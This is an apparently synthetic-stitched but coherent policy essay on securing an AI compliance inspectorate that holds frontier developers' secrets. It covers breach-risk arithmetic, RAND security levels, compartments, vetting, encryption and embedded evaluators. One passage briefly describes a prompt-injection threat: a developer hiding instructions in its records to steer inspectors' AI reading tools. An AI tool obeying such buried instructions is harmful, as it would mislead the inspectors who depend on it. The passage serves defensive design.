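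Anderson suggested making the critical part of a system small enough for the defender to find nearly all the flaws. He thought commercial software companies were unlikely to do this, because it would make work harder for the developers who write applications for their platforms. A compliance body has no such developers to please, so it could run very little software and check it thoroughly. This may be a better use of a large budget than defending a complicated system.

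### A rough calculation

Simple arithmetic helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose *n* developers each have a probability *q* of a serious breach in a given year. If the loss of all of one developer's valuable secrets counts as one unit, a "developer-equivalent", then the expected annual loss without any outside inspector is *n* × *q*. With five developers and a 10% chance each, that is 0.5 developer-equivalents a year.

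Now add a compliance body that holds a share *s* of each developer's secrets, and let *p* be its own yearly probability of a breach. If the breaches are independent, the added expected loss is:

*n* × *s* × *p* × (1 − *q*)

The last term is included because a thief who has already robbed the developer that year gains nothing more from the body's copy. If the body holds 30% of each developer's secrets and has a 4% chance of a breach, the added loss is 5 × 0.3 × 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.054, or about a tenth of the existing risk.

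The alternative is five separate auditors, one for each developer. Suppose each is less well defended than the shared body and has a 10% chance of a breach.

| | No inspector | One shared body | Five separate auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added expected loss | 0 | 0.054 | 0.135 |
| Total expected loss | 0.5 | 0.554 | 0.635 |
| Yearly chance that all five developers are exposed | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 25 | About 1 in 4,000 |

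All of these inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the real values and they can't be estimated from the biased list of cases. The structure of the calculation is more useful than the numbers.

The number of bodies does not by itself change the expected loss. The single body has a lower expected loss here only because its chance of a breach is 4% and the auditors' is 10%. If its chance were also 10%, its expected loss would be the same as theirs. A shared body would therefore lose less on average only if it were better defended.

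The shared body is far worse in the bottom row. It raises the risk that every developer loses something in the same year from practically zero to 4%, about 160 times the risk with separate auditors. The losses differ in size, since each developer would have lost everything without an inspector but loses 30% in a breach at the body. Still, a 4% yearly risk adds up to about a one-in-three chance over ten years.

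How much it matters that one body holds every developer's secrets depends on what the thief wants. Someone copying training methods may learn little from the fifth developer after reading the first four, because the companies probably use many of the same techniques. In that case, losing all five developers' secrets is less than five times as bad as losing one developer's. But for someone who wants to attack AI systems, a single list of every developer's weaknesses may be worth more than five separate lists. A single breach could also make rivals who have agreed to hold back their models all lose confidence in the agreement at once.

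The share *s* matters as much as *p*, because halving either one halves the added loss. The body may also find it easier to control what it keeps than who attacks it. Keeping 5% of each developer's secrets instead of 30% would cut the added loss to 0.009. Separating clients' files would also help. If an intruder typically reached only two of the five developers' files, as happened on a larger scale at Deloitte, the added loss would fall from 0.054 to about 0.022.

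### When separate auditors are not really separate

The advantage of separate auditors depends heavily on independence, the least realistic assumption in the calculation. The auditors would probably share some software, as PwC and EY did with MOVEit. The March attack on LiteLLM exposed more than 430,000 automated systems for building software, according to an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK in SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK reconstructed this figure and says it needs independent checking. Even if it is several times too high, a single attack could easily hit five auditors.

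If two percentage points of each auditor's 10% risk come from a flaw that would hit all five together, the expected loss stays the same, but the yearly chance that all five developers are exposed rises from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 50. That is half the risk of the shared body, rather than a small fraction of it.

The auditors would have little time to warn one another. Martin reports that in the October attack on LiteLLM, the hacker uploaded the malicious version and within about four and a half hours was testing stolen cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach.

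Even in a market with several auditors, several developers can depend on the same one. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that AI security incidents at the three companies involved the same outside tester.

A developer might also hire more than one auditor, perhaps to get a second opinion. If two auditors hold the same 30% of its secrets, a thief needs to get into only one of them. With a 10% risk at each, the added loss across five developers rises from 0.135 to about 0.26. *The Economics of Information Security*, by Anderson and Moore, describes the general result, from a model by the economist Hal Varian. Adding participants makes a system less reliable when security depends on the weakest one, but more reliable when it depends on everyone's combined effort, as in searching for flaws. Keeping copies of a secret safe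 depends on the weakest holder, so a second opinion is safer if the second auditor looks at something different.

### If a bigger prize attracts more attackers

The 4% figure also assumes that attackers would try no harder to get into the shared body than into a small auditor. Abelson and colleagues would expect them to try harder. If the shared body holds 30% of the secrets of each of five developers, it has one and a half developers' worth, five times as much as a separate auditor and more than any single developer.

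Suppose the 4% is the body's risk if attackers put in only as much effort as they would against a small auditor. The table shows how the result changes as they put in more effort because the prize is larger.

| Response to a prize five times as large | Body's yearly risk | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 4% | 0.054 |
| Risk doubles | 8% | 0.108 |
| Risk rises two and a half times | 10% | 0.135, equal to five auditors |
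| Five times as many attempts, each with a 4% chance | About 18% | About 0.25 |

The shared body loses its advantage once the bigger prize makes a breach two and a half times as likely. If attackers responded in full proportion to the size of the prize, the shared body would add almost twice as much expected loss as the five auditors, and it would still be much more likely to expose everyone at once.

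Foreign intelligence services might respond suddenly when secrets are pooled in one body. Suppose a developer's secrets are worth $100 million to a foreign state, and a separate auditor holds $30 million worth of them. A $10 million operation against that auditor makes sense only if its chance of success is at least 33%. If a shared body holds $150 million worth of secrets, the same operation makes sense at about 7%. Many operations would therefore be worth trying against the shared body but not against any of the auditors. Intelligence services don't work like investors, but they do have to choose where to send their people.

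A state that targets the body may put less effort into targeting developers. This is plausible for the few operations it cares about most, but less plausible for ordinary ones, because RAND thinks the most capable states can run more than 100 of those a year, enough to try the body and every developer.

A breach of the body could also make the developers easier to steal from, by revealing their security plans or the names of their systems. If it raised each developer's chance of a breach in the following year from 10% to 30%, the extra loss would be up to 0.04, not far short of the original 0.054. This is a reason to take extra care with documents about security, even if they would be worth little to a competitor.

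A shared body seems likely to lose less information on average than separate auditors only if it is much better defended, by enough to offset the extra attention it attracts from spies. Even then, it would be the worse choice for anyone who mainly fears losing everything at once.

### Who bears the loss

The body probably would not pay for such good defences, because most of the loss from a breach would fall on the developers. Anderson's best-known example of this problem is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money better, and they had much less fraud.

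A model by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb gives an idea of how large the gap could be. In the model, an organisation chooses how much to spend on security by weighing each extra dollar against the reduction in its expected loss. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) explain in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that for two broad classes of problem, the best amount never exceeds about 37% (1/*e*) of the expected loss. Other researchers have since extended the result to many more cases and found some in which it fails.

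Suppose a breach of the compliance body would cost the developers $1 billion and, without further spending, has a 40% chance of happening. The expected loss is $400 million, so spending up to about $147 million on prevention could be worthwhile. If the body itself would lose only $20 million, in repairs and fees, its own expected loss is $8 million. A body that considered only its own losses would never spend more than about $3 million, which could be a small fraction of what its clients would want. The $147 million and $3 million figures are ceilings, and the right amount could be well below them.

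One remedy is to make the body liable for breaches. Anderson and Moore describe a long-standing view among legal theorists that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. But a small inspectorate couldn't pay a $1 billion claim, and once a claim is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one gives it no more reason to prevent a breach. Insurance could help, but insurers dislike risks that produce many claims together, and a breach at a shared body might bring claims from every developer at once. The OPCW's founding treaty exempts the organization from liability for leaks by its staff.

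The developers could pay for the security. With a shared body, each would be tempted to let the others pay, and the one with the most to lose might pay most of the bill. Anderson and Moore discuss a related model, by Danezis and Anderson, in which the members of a network choose how much to spend on resisting a censor. Members spend more when they are protecting material they care about, which makes the network harder to censor. By analogy, a developer might be more willing to pay to defend an auditor that held only that developer's files. This is an advantage of separate auditors, though the model concerns censorship, not theft.

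Separate auditors have their own incentive problem because they compete for clients, and companies can shop around for the easiest certificate. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that about 3% of websites were malicious, but about 8% of those certified by one large vendor were. An auditor that spent heavily on security would have to charge more than one that didn't, and clients can't easily tell which is more secure. A minimum security standard for every auditor would partly address this, and a shared body would need one too.

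### How secure the developers are

Hurel and colleagues note that developers restrict outsiders' access partly because of security concerns. Security is a stronger reason to restrict access if developers already keep their secrets safe, but their record of doing so is mixed.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, but, as at Deloitte and the EMA, people had discussed secrets in a place that was easier to break into.

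Google's best-known loss of trade secrets was to one of its own engineers, Linwei Ding. Starting in May 2022, Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems to a personal account, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The copying went on for about a year, even though Google had far more money for security than any inspectorate would. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

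OpenAI was quicker to notice a suspected insider in 2026. On 30 September its staff found a recording device in the back of a television in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The device had been there for about two days, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and who, they say, had no authority to attend meetings in that room.

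The FBI says the engineer used his wife's AI chatbot to work out how to plant the device, and that the couple and a relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia (Gioino 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). A court has kept him in custody after prosecutors pointed to his money and his ties to the country (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). These are allegations, and the charge is illegal recording, not espionage. When the Department of Justice announced the arrest, it did not say that any government was behind the alleged recording. If the account is right, someone who already worked at the company thought an executive's conversation was worth the risk of prison. Senior inspectors would have similar conversations about several companies.

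Anthropic has also exposed information by accident. In March 2026 a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos early, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, treats these lapses and the Mythos break-in as signs that baseline security is low. It puts the leading developers at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, enough to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a determined state. This is one author's estimate, and the essay acknowledges that Anthropic has some SL4 measures. Ding's year of copying predates the estimate, but it gives some reason to wonder whether the companies fully meet SL3 against insiders.

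A compliance body adds proportionally less risk when the developers' own security is weak. If a leading intelligence service has a 50% chance of getting into each developer in a given year, the expected loss is 2.5 developer-equivalents, and a body with a 4% risk adds only 0.03. The body is unlikely to resist such an attacker so much better than the developers do, but even a 50% risk would add 0.375, or 15%. A developer that can't keep out a state's intelligence service therefore has a fairly weak security argument for refusing inspectors.

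The argument gets stronger as developers improve their security. If they cut their risk to 1% a year, the expected loss without an inspector falls to 0.05. A body still at 4% would add 0.059, more than doubling the total. If the body's security stays the same, a level that looked reasonable next to the developers of 2026 could make it the easiest target a few years later.

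## Security requirements for a body that holds the secrets

To avoid becoming the easiest target, a compliance body would need to be at least as secure as the best-defended developer it inspects. RAND's 2024 report on model weights already sets a similar expectation for suppliers: from SL3 upwards, developers should require any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach their sensitive material to match their own security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* urges developers to protect their riskiest internal models against the state attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. If they do, a body that holds test results for those models would need SL4 as well.

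### What the higher levels require

RAND wrote its security requirements for AI developers protecting model weights, but many of the requirements would suit any organisation with secrets that a state wants. Each security level includes the requirements of all the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | A separate protected setup with a physical limit on outgoing data | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof hardware that nobody has yet built |
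| Entry to the data centre | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints | No one or two people can get in without further approval | Several armed guards, and nobody works alone |
| Staff | Background checks, with new screening every six months for sensitive roles | A programme like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel | Bodyguards and counter-intelligence support |
| Security team | At least two dozen people, or 5% of staff if that is more | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state attackers | A dedicated team searching for unknown flaws |
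| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

An independent layer is one that should still hold after every other layer has failed. SL3 also limits how many people can access the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on them through an interface that restricts the output, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operations. Given this disagreement, a body that met every item on the SL4 list still couldn't be sure of stopping an intelligence service.

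RAND doubted that anyone could use ordinary products to defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. This concern applies less to a compliance body than to AI developers, who have to keep their models online to sell them. A compliance body doesn't sell its inspection reports, so it can keep them offline.

One SL4 rule bars outsiders from ever accessing the weights or entering the protected setup. A developer that followed this literally could let a compliance body query a model, but couldn't let inspectors examine the model's internals where it runs. Allowing that would require an exception for inspectors, which would give spies a reason to pose as inspectors.

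### Work on SL5 since 2024

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) proposed a national effort to bring American AI systems up to SL5, the top security level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has since produced the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, with contributions from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

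The draft, dated March 2026, is a partial plan for reaching SL5, which nobody could previously do. It concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, specially designed chips and staff vetting. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

A compliance body could adopt some of the plan sooner than a developer could. The hardest parts concern AI chips, which would have to hide their memory from the computers that control them, and a body that only reads documents doesn't need those chips. It would still need the rooms, which under the draft standard have radio shielding, soundproofed walls, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. A few such rooms should cost far less than a data centre.

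### Why a limit on copying protects weights but not reports

Several of the measures above rely on frontier models being very large files. If the connection out of a protected room is slow enough, a thief inside the system can't get the weights out before someone notices. At 1 megabit per second, 1 terabyte of weights takes about 93 days to copy. The same limit does little to protect a 5-megabyte inspection report, which takes 40 seconds.

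Stricter limits don't solve the problem. The table applies the example limits that RAND gives for each level to the same two files.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte of weights | 5-megabyte reports that could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | One every 40 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (SL3) | About 285 years | About 700 a year |
| 5% of the weights' size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 10,000 a year |
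| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 20 months | 10,000 a month |

The times for weights are on the long side, because a thief might need only a compressed copy or part of the model. RAND advises planners to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut the 93 days to about nine. A security team would still have a chance to stop a theft that took nine days, but not one that took 40 seconds.

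According to Thiergart and colleagues, a cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than whatever legitimately has to leave. For an inspectorate, that means its reports. The more useful part of the SL5 rules is the requirement that several people review and approve anything taken out of the isolated network, however small. Review is slow, but an inspectorate sends out few documents.

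Nobody can review what an inspector remembers. Training methods can leak in a conversation or through a glimpse of a screen, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments to protect them, limiting how much any one person or computer can access. Compartments also suit inspection reports better than a slow data connection does.

### RUSI's controls and who is responsible for them

The most relevant list of controls for outside inspectors is the one that Hurel and colleagues drew up for the RUSI taskforce. It covers seven threats and divides the controls into technical measures, procedures and contract terms. This is a selection:

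| Threat | Technical measures | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Environments that allow no exports | Staff screening, session logs, rules for storing transcripts | Duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Ban on collecting answers to train another model |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that block data from leaving | Security training | Notice of incidents, joint security standards |
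| Stolen logins | Hardware keys, least privilege | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access, notice of breaches |
| Lingering access | Logins that expire automatically | Checklists for the end of a project | End dates for access |

The full table also shows who is responsible for each entry. Developers alone are responsible for all the technical measures and one set of procedures, and they share responsibility for the rest with evaluators.

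This division makes sense when an evaluator works through the developer's own systems, as most do today. It would not work for a body with its own archive, because no developer should run the logins or read the access logs for a system that also holds its competitors' files. The body would have to take over most of the measures in the technical column. It would also have to add protection against tampering, which the table omits even though the taskforce lists model manipulation among its threats.

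### Keeping intruders out of the archive

The body would keep developers' files on an isolated network and use ordinary email only for matters such as travel and appointments. Inspectors will break this rule if it makes their work too hard. Someone who has to queue for a terminal may type a summary on a laptop instead, which is roughly how sensitive material got into the email systems at Deloitte and the OCC. The isolated network therefore needs its own messaging system and enough terminals.

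The body still has to bring in files, and a spy who had broken into one developer could hide malicious code in a document that the body then carries into the room holding every other developer's documents. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping all outside material in a physically separate area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing whatever the screening flags.

The draft standard also calls for screening for text that manipulates AI systems. This would matter if inspectors used AI tools to read thousands of pages, since a developer with something to hide could bury instructions to those tools in its own records. The standard acknowledges that current detection methods aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers, so the body shouldn't give an AI tool that reads one developer's files access to another's.

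From SL2 upwards, RAND requires hardware security keys for logins. These small devices prove a user's identity only to the genuine site, so a fake login page can't capture a code that an attacker could reuse. The keys are cheap, so a body would have little excuse for not using them. Least privilege means giving each user and program only the access needed for the current task, and removing it afterwards. At SL3, all access lapses unless someone renews it.

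Each developer's files would have their own compartment. The scale that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose for protecting training methods shows how far this could go:

- **Level 2:** staff share sensitive work only with the teams that need it, without formal barriers.
- **Level 3:** the organisation defines each compartment, lists who may enter it and monitors what passes between compartments.
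- **Level 4:** compartments have separate encryption, and the operating system stops even an administrator in one from reading files in another.
- **Level 5:** nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and different compartments buy equipment through different suppliers.

Level 4 would deal with the all-powerful administrator accounts that intruders used at Deloitte and the OCC. Level 5 is harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Inspectors need to do this less often, since whether one company kept its promise rarely depends on a rival's methods. But someone has to compare the findings to make sure that the body judges every developer by the same standard, perhaps using short summaries that leave out how each model works.

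Separate compartments also require more specialists, who are scarce. If it takes six specialists to inspect a developer properly, separate teams for five developers need 30, whereas a shared team could be smaller because its members could move between inspections.

At SL4, a compliance body may run only approved programs, and someone has to check every component they depend on. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail such a review because they rely on so much outside code. The body could run those platforms on separate test machines and keep little more than a document reader and a search tool on the machines that hold the archive.

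### Protecting the records and the signing key

An intruder who can edit the logs can hide a theft, as DigiNotar's attacker partly did. At SL4, logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, so someone who controls the main system can add entries but can't change existing ones. The body can also make the record tamper-evident by including in each entry a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that anyone who alters an old entry also has to alter every later one. If the body sent the latest fingerprint to all the developers every day, which would reveal nothing about the contents, even its own director couldn't rewrite last month's test results undetected.

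The system protects records only after someone has entered them. An inspector who has taken a bribe can enter a false finding, and the system will preserve it. The remedy is to have a second inspector repeat some of the tests.

The key that signs verdicts should never exist on an ordinary computer. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping important keys in protected hardware and using technical controls to require two people to authorise critical operations. One way to do this is to split a key into shares so that signing a verdict takes any three of five officers. A spy would then have to recruit three people instead of one. It would also help if the officers came from different countries or answered to different employers.

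SL5 rules out a backup method for recovering lost keys, because attackers could target it. Losing a signing key does little harm, since the body can create a new one and announce the change. Losing the key to an archive would destroy the evidence behind past verdicts, which might benefit a developer accused of cheating. The body would have to decide in advance whether losing the archive key or having a recovery system attacked is the greater risk.

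Some leak-detection methods don't suit an inspectorate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "canary traps" at level 4, which give each reader slightly different false details so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. False details in safety records could lead inspectors to the wrong verdict. Hidden marks that leave the content unchanged would be safer, though a thief can remove them by retyping the text.

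### Testing the defences and warning developers

From SL3, RAND recommends having an elite outside team attack the system, with ample funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's login. The login matters because it lets the team test what a bribed inspector could do. At SL4, the team also needs experience dealing with foreign intelligence services. Also at SL4, software inside the protected area continually tries to send data out, to check that such attempts fail.

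These exercises test whether someone can steal weights. A compliance body should also ask its testers to try to forge a verdict, alter a test result without leaving a trace, and get from one developer's compartment into another's. The testers can use dummy files instead of real secrets. Their report would show how to break into the body, so it needs the same protection as the developers' files.

Developers need to know quickly if an intruder gets in. The RUSI controls include breach notices as a contract term but set no deadline. The bank regulators promise notice within 72 hours, but only from when they know which banks a breach affected. The body could avoid that delay by keeping an up-to-date list of what it holds from each developer. As soon as it suspected a breach, it could send each developer its own list and warn that an intruder may have seen everything on it. Developers would get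 some false alarms, but they could start changing passwords and fixing known weaknesses the same day. Sending separate lists also avoids telling one developer what a competitor may have lost.

### Vetting, clearances and neutrality

None of these measures stops an inspector from selling a file they have permission to read. RAND's experts estimated that an attacker on the scale of a criminal syndicate had a 60–80% chance of bribing or extorting its way into a given target. For a leading state's top-priority operations, they put the chance above 80%. They thought getting a spy hired was harder, with a 40–60% chance for a standard state operation, though again above 80% for a top-priority one. These are rough averages of opinion about an arbitrary target, but by these estimates a body with weak vetting would probably be easier to compromise by bribing its staff than by hacking its systems.

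The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and people in the most sensitive jobs also go through interviews and new checks every 13 months. Some have to report foreign contacts and travel. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough to keep out a leading state's spies, because companies can't search the records that governments can.

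Colleagues can also help by reporting worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, other people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. Reporting works only if staff know what to look for and trust whoever receives the report.

Requiring government clearances would give better protection but make hiring harder, because governments generally reserve clearances for their own citizens, and many of the world's AI specialists work in countries where they are not citizens. If all the staff held American clearances, no Chinese developer would regard the body as neutral. Alternatively, the body could pair inspectors vetted by different governments and require both to be present when a file is opened. This would make secret copying harder, but both governments would have a trained inspector who had seen the files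 and could remember what was in them.

The strictest rules would also interfere with the work. At the top two levels for training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, a ban on remote work, reviews of social media posts and living quarters on site. But inspectors have to visit developers, sometimes at short notice. The rules could also make hiring harder, because people with the right skills can earn a great deal at a developer that doesn't restrict their personal travel.

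The body would also need the help of a host state's counter-intelligence service, since only a government can watch foreign spies and expel them, as the Dutch did for the OPCW. But a service that vets the staff learns who they are, what debts they have and which of them might be recruited as spies. The host could agree in writing that information will flow only from its service to the body, as Hans Blix insisted for UN weapons inspections in Iraq, but rivals could not be sure the host was complying.

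These security requirements are expensive to meet. If each member of an SL4 security team costs $300,000 a year, a team of 100 costs $30 million a year, and a small inspectorate might have more security staff than inspectors.

### AI-assisted attacks

AI lets attackers do more with the same team and budget. Frontier models can now find previously unknown software flaws on their own, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Anthropic's Mythos was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a standard test of hacking ability. Nevo warned in 2025 that AI would increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A criminal group with $1 million may soon be able to carry out an operation that used to take an intelligence service and $10 million, if it can't already. SL3 may therefore no longer protect a body that chose it because it expected attacks only from criminals.

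Defenders also have less time to fix flaws. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The SL3 rules from 2024 allow two days to install critical updates on staff devices and seven days on the main systems. At the 2026 speed, attackers could be using a flaw for most of either period.

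Updating faster carries a different risk, because the update itself may be malicious. In March 2026, waiting a day protected users from a tampered version of LiteLLM. A body with very little software could avoid some of this trade-off by having its own staff use AI tools to examine each critical update within hours. AISI engineers used such tools to find a serious weakness in their own platform for less than £150. Defenders can also give the AI the complete design and code, which an outside attacker may not have.

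### Files stolen now and decrypted later

Encrypted data can become readable years after it is stolen. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA, a widely used encryption method, though the newer US "post-quantum" standards are designed to resist such machines. A mathematical discovery by people or AI could also weaken a method that had seemed secure.

A spy can copy an archive's encrypted files now and decrypt them once a method becomes available, so even a weakness that nobody can exploit today is a problem. The chemical plants' security plans at CISA seemed safe because the intruder could have taken only encrypted files, but they are safe only as long as the encryption holds. By the time it is broken, old passwords and fixed flaws will be worthless, but data-centre layouts and some training methods may still be useful.

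An archive's exposure depends on which part of its encryption fails. Systems typically use one method to encrypt a file's contents and another to exchange the keys, and the post-quantum standards replace the key-exchange method. If that method fails, files that developers sent over the internet are at greater risk than files encrypted with a key that never left the building.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place post-quantum encryption at the fourth of their five levels, among the defences against states. A new body should use it from the first day, because switching later won't protect files that someone has already copied.

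The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) would protect links between sites with two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. This guards against a fault in one manufacturer's product, but an attacker could get through both devices if they use the same weak algorithm, so this provision also needs review.

Signatures are at risk too, because someone who breaks the algorithm can forge a verdict without stealing the key. A broken signature scheme is easier to repair than lost secrecy. The body can sign its old verdicts again with a stronger algorithm, and the daily fingerprints would help show which ones existed before the switch.

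### Who inspects the inspector

Nobody can currently certify that a body meets SL4. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the draft SL5 standard covers only the items that take longest to arrange. Another RAND study looked for lessons that could apply to AI in seven American security compliance regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. An inspectorate would need a similar regime for its own security.

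Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that oversees the firms auditing American listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could punish a bad auditor by withdrawing its accreditation. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

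An overseer can credibly threaten to revoke an inspection body's accreditation when developers can hire another body. If one shared body does all the inspections, closing it would stop them all, and the overseer would hesitate to do that over a security lapse. The overseer would therefore need lesser penalties, such as barring the body from taking new files or replacing its head of security.

If the compliance body's overseer collected copies of the developers' secrets, spies would have another place to steal them from. The overseer can judge the body's security without those copies by examining its logs, interviewing staff, watching a signing ceremony and sending in testers to look for dummy files. Checking whether the body's verdicts are right is harder, because someone has to see the evidence. The overseer could review the evidence for a small sample of verdicts in the body's own rooms.

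Rival developers are poorly placed to carry out the security assessment themselves, even though the RUSI controls make it a joint responsibility before access begins. A developer that wanted to avoid inspection could always find a reason to fail the body, and one that assessed it thoroughly would learn exactly how it protects competitors' secrets. An assessor that no developer controls could give all of them the same report.

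### Who pays after a breach

Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. Hurel and colleagues also list waivers for good-faith research. An inspector shouldn't face a lawsuit for discovering that a model is dangerous. But an overly broad waiver could also excuse a body that left an administrator's account without a second login step.

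Even with clear rules, a developer would struggle to win compensation for a leak. It would have to prove that the leak came from the body and not from the developer's own offices, which hold the same documents. Hidden marks in the body's copies would help if the stolen copy surfaced. The developer would also have to show what the secret was worth, possibly by describing it in court.

Fixed payments would avoid most of this. The body and the developers could agree in advance on a sum for each class of document, payable once investigators confirm that an intruder had access to it, whether or not anyone can prove a loss. The body would pay the first part itself, to give it a reason to be careful, and a fund built from developers' fees would pay the rest. If five developers each paid in $20 million a year, the fund would hold $500 million after five years, half of the $1 billion loss in the earlier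 example. If a breach happened in the first year, only $100 million would be available.

A government could guarantee the rest. For an American body with American clients, that is mainly a question of money. If the body also inspected Chinese developers, Congress might have to vote to compensate a Chinese company for secrets that American spies had stolen.

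## Designs that leave the body with little to steal

The compensation fund could be smaller if the body held fewer of developers' secrets, and some designs would leave the body with almost none. The secrets still have to be kept somewhere, so each design gives attackers a different target, and most of the designs make the inspector's job harder.

### Inspectors inside the developer's building

The simplest design is to send inspectors to the developer, where they read documents on its computers, leave their notes behind and take away only their conclusions.

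Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a permanent version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Each frontier developer would give a team of "embedded evaluators" the kind of access employees have. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei cites supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law on frontier AI.

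On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was starting to give a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This access is much deeper than any that Brundage and colleagues knew of in January.

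A thief who broke into METR's network should find little of what the six people have seen, as long as they don't discuss it in METR's email. The six themselves would be a better target, because their logins work inside Anthropic. But Anthropic already runs that risk with its own staff, and six more people add little to it. A body that used this design for several developers would need a different team at each.

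Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for visiting inspectors, including on-site document rooms, escorts and accounts that deactivate automatically. Escorts suit a short visit better than a permanent team. An engineer may also be less frank with an inspector when a company escort is listening.

A larger drawback is that outsiders can't see the evidence. Between August and October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers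 go faster. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

A rival developer reading that report would learn the verdict and very little else. Any compliance body would offer its members a similar arrangement, but here the inspected company chose the redactions. Under the terms for the embedded team, Anthropic can't veto findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Competitors would probably want someone else to make that decision.

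Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

### A test inside protected hardware

On-site inspection still reveals the secrets to inspectors. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from seeing inside, could hide those secrets from the inspectors too.

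Suppose an auditor has a set of test questions and a developer has a model. The developer won't hand over the weights. The auditor won't hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system in which the model and the questions meet inside the hardware:

1. The auditor agrees the test code and the questions with a regulator.
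2. A protected area of the computer, called an enclave, starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates a fresh encryption key. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends the weights, and the auditor sends the code and questions, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
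5. The hardware signs a second statement, tying the result to digital fingerprints of the exact model, code and questions. This goes into a public log.

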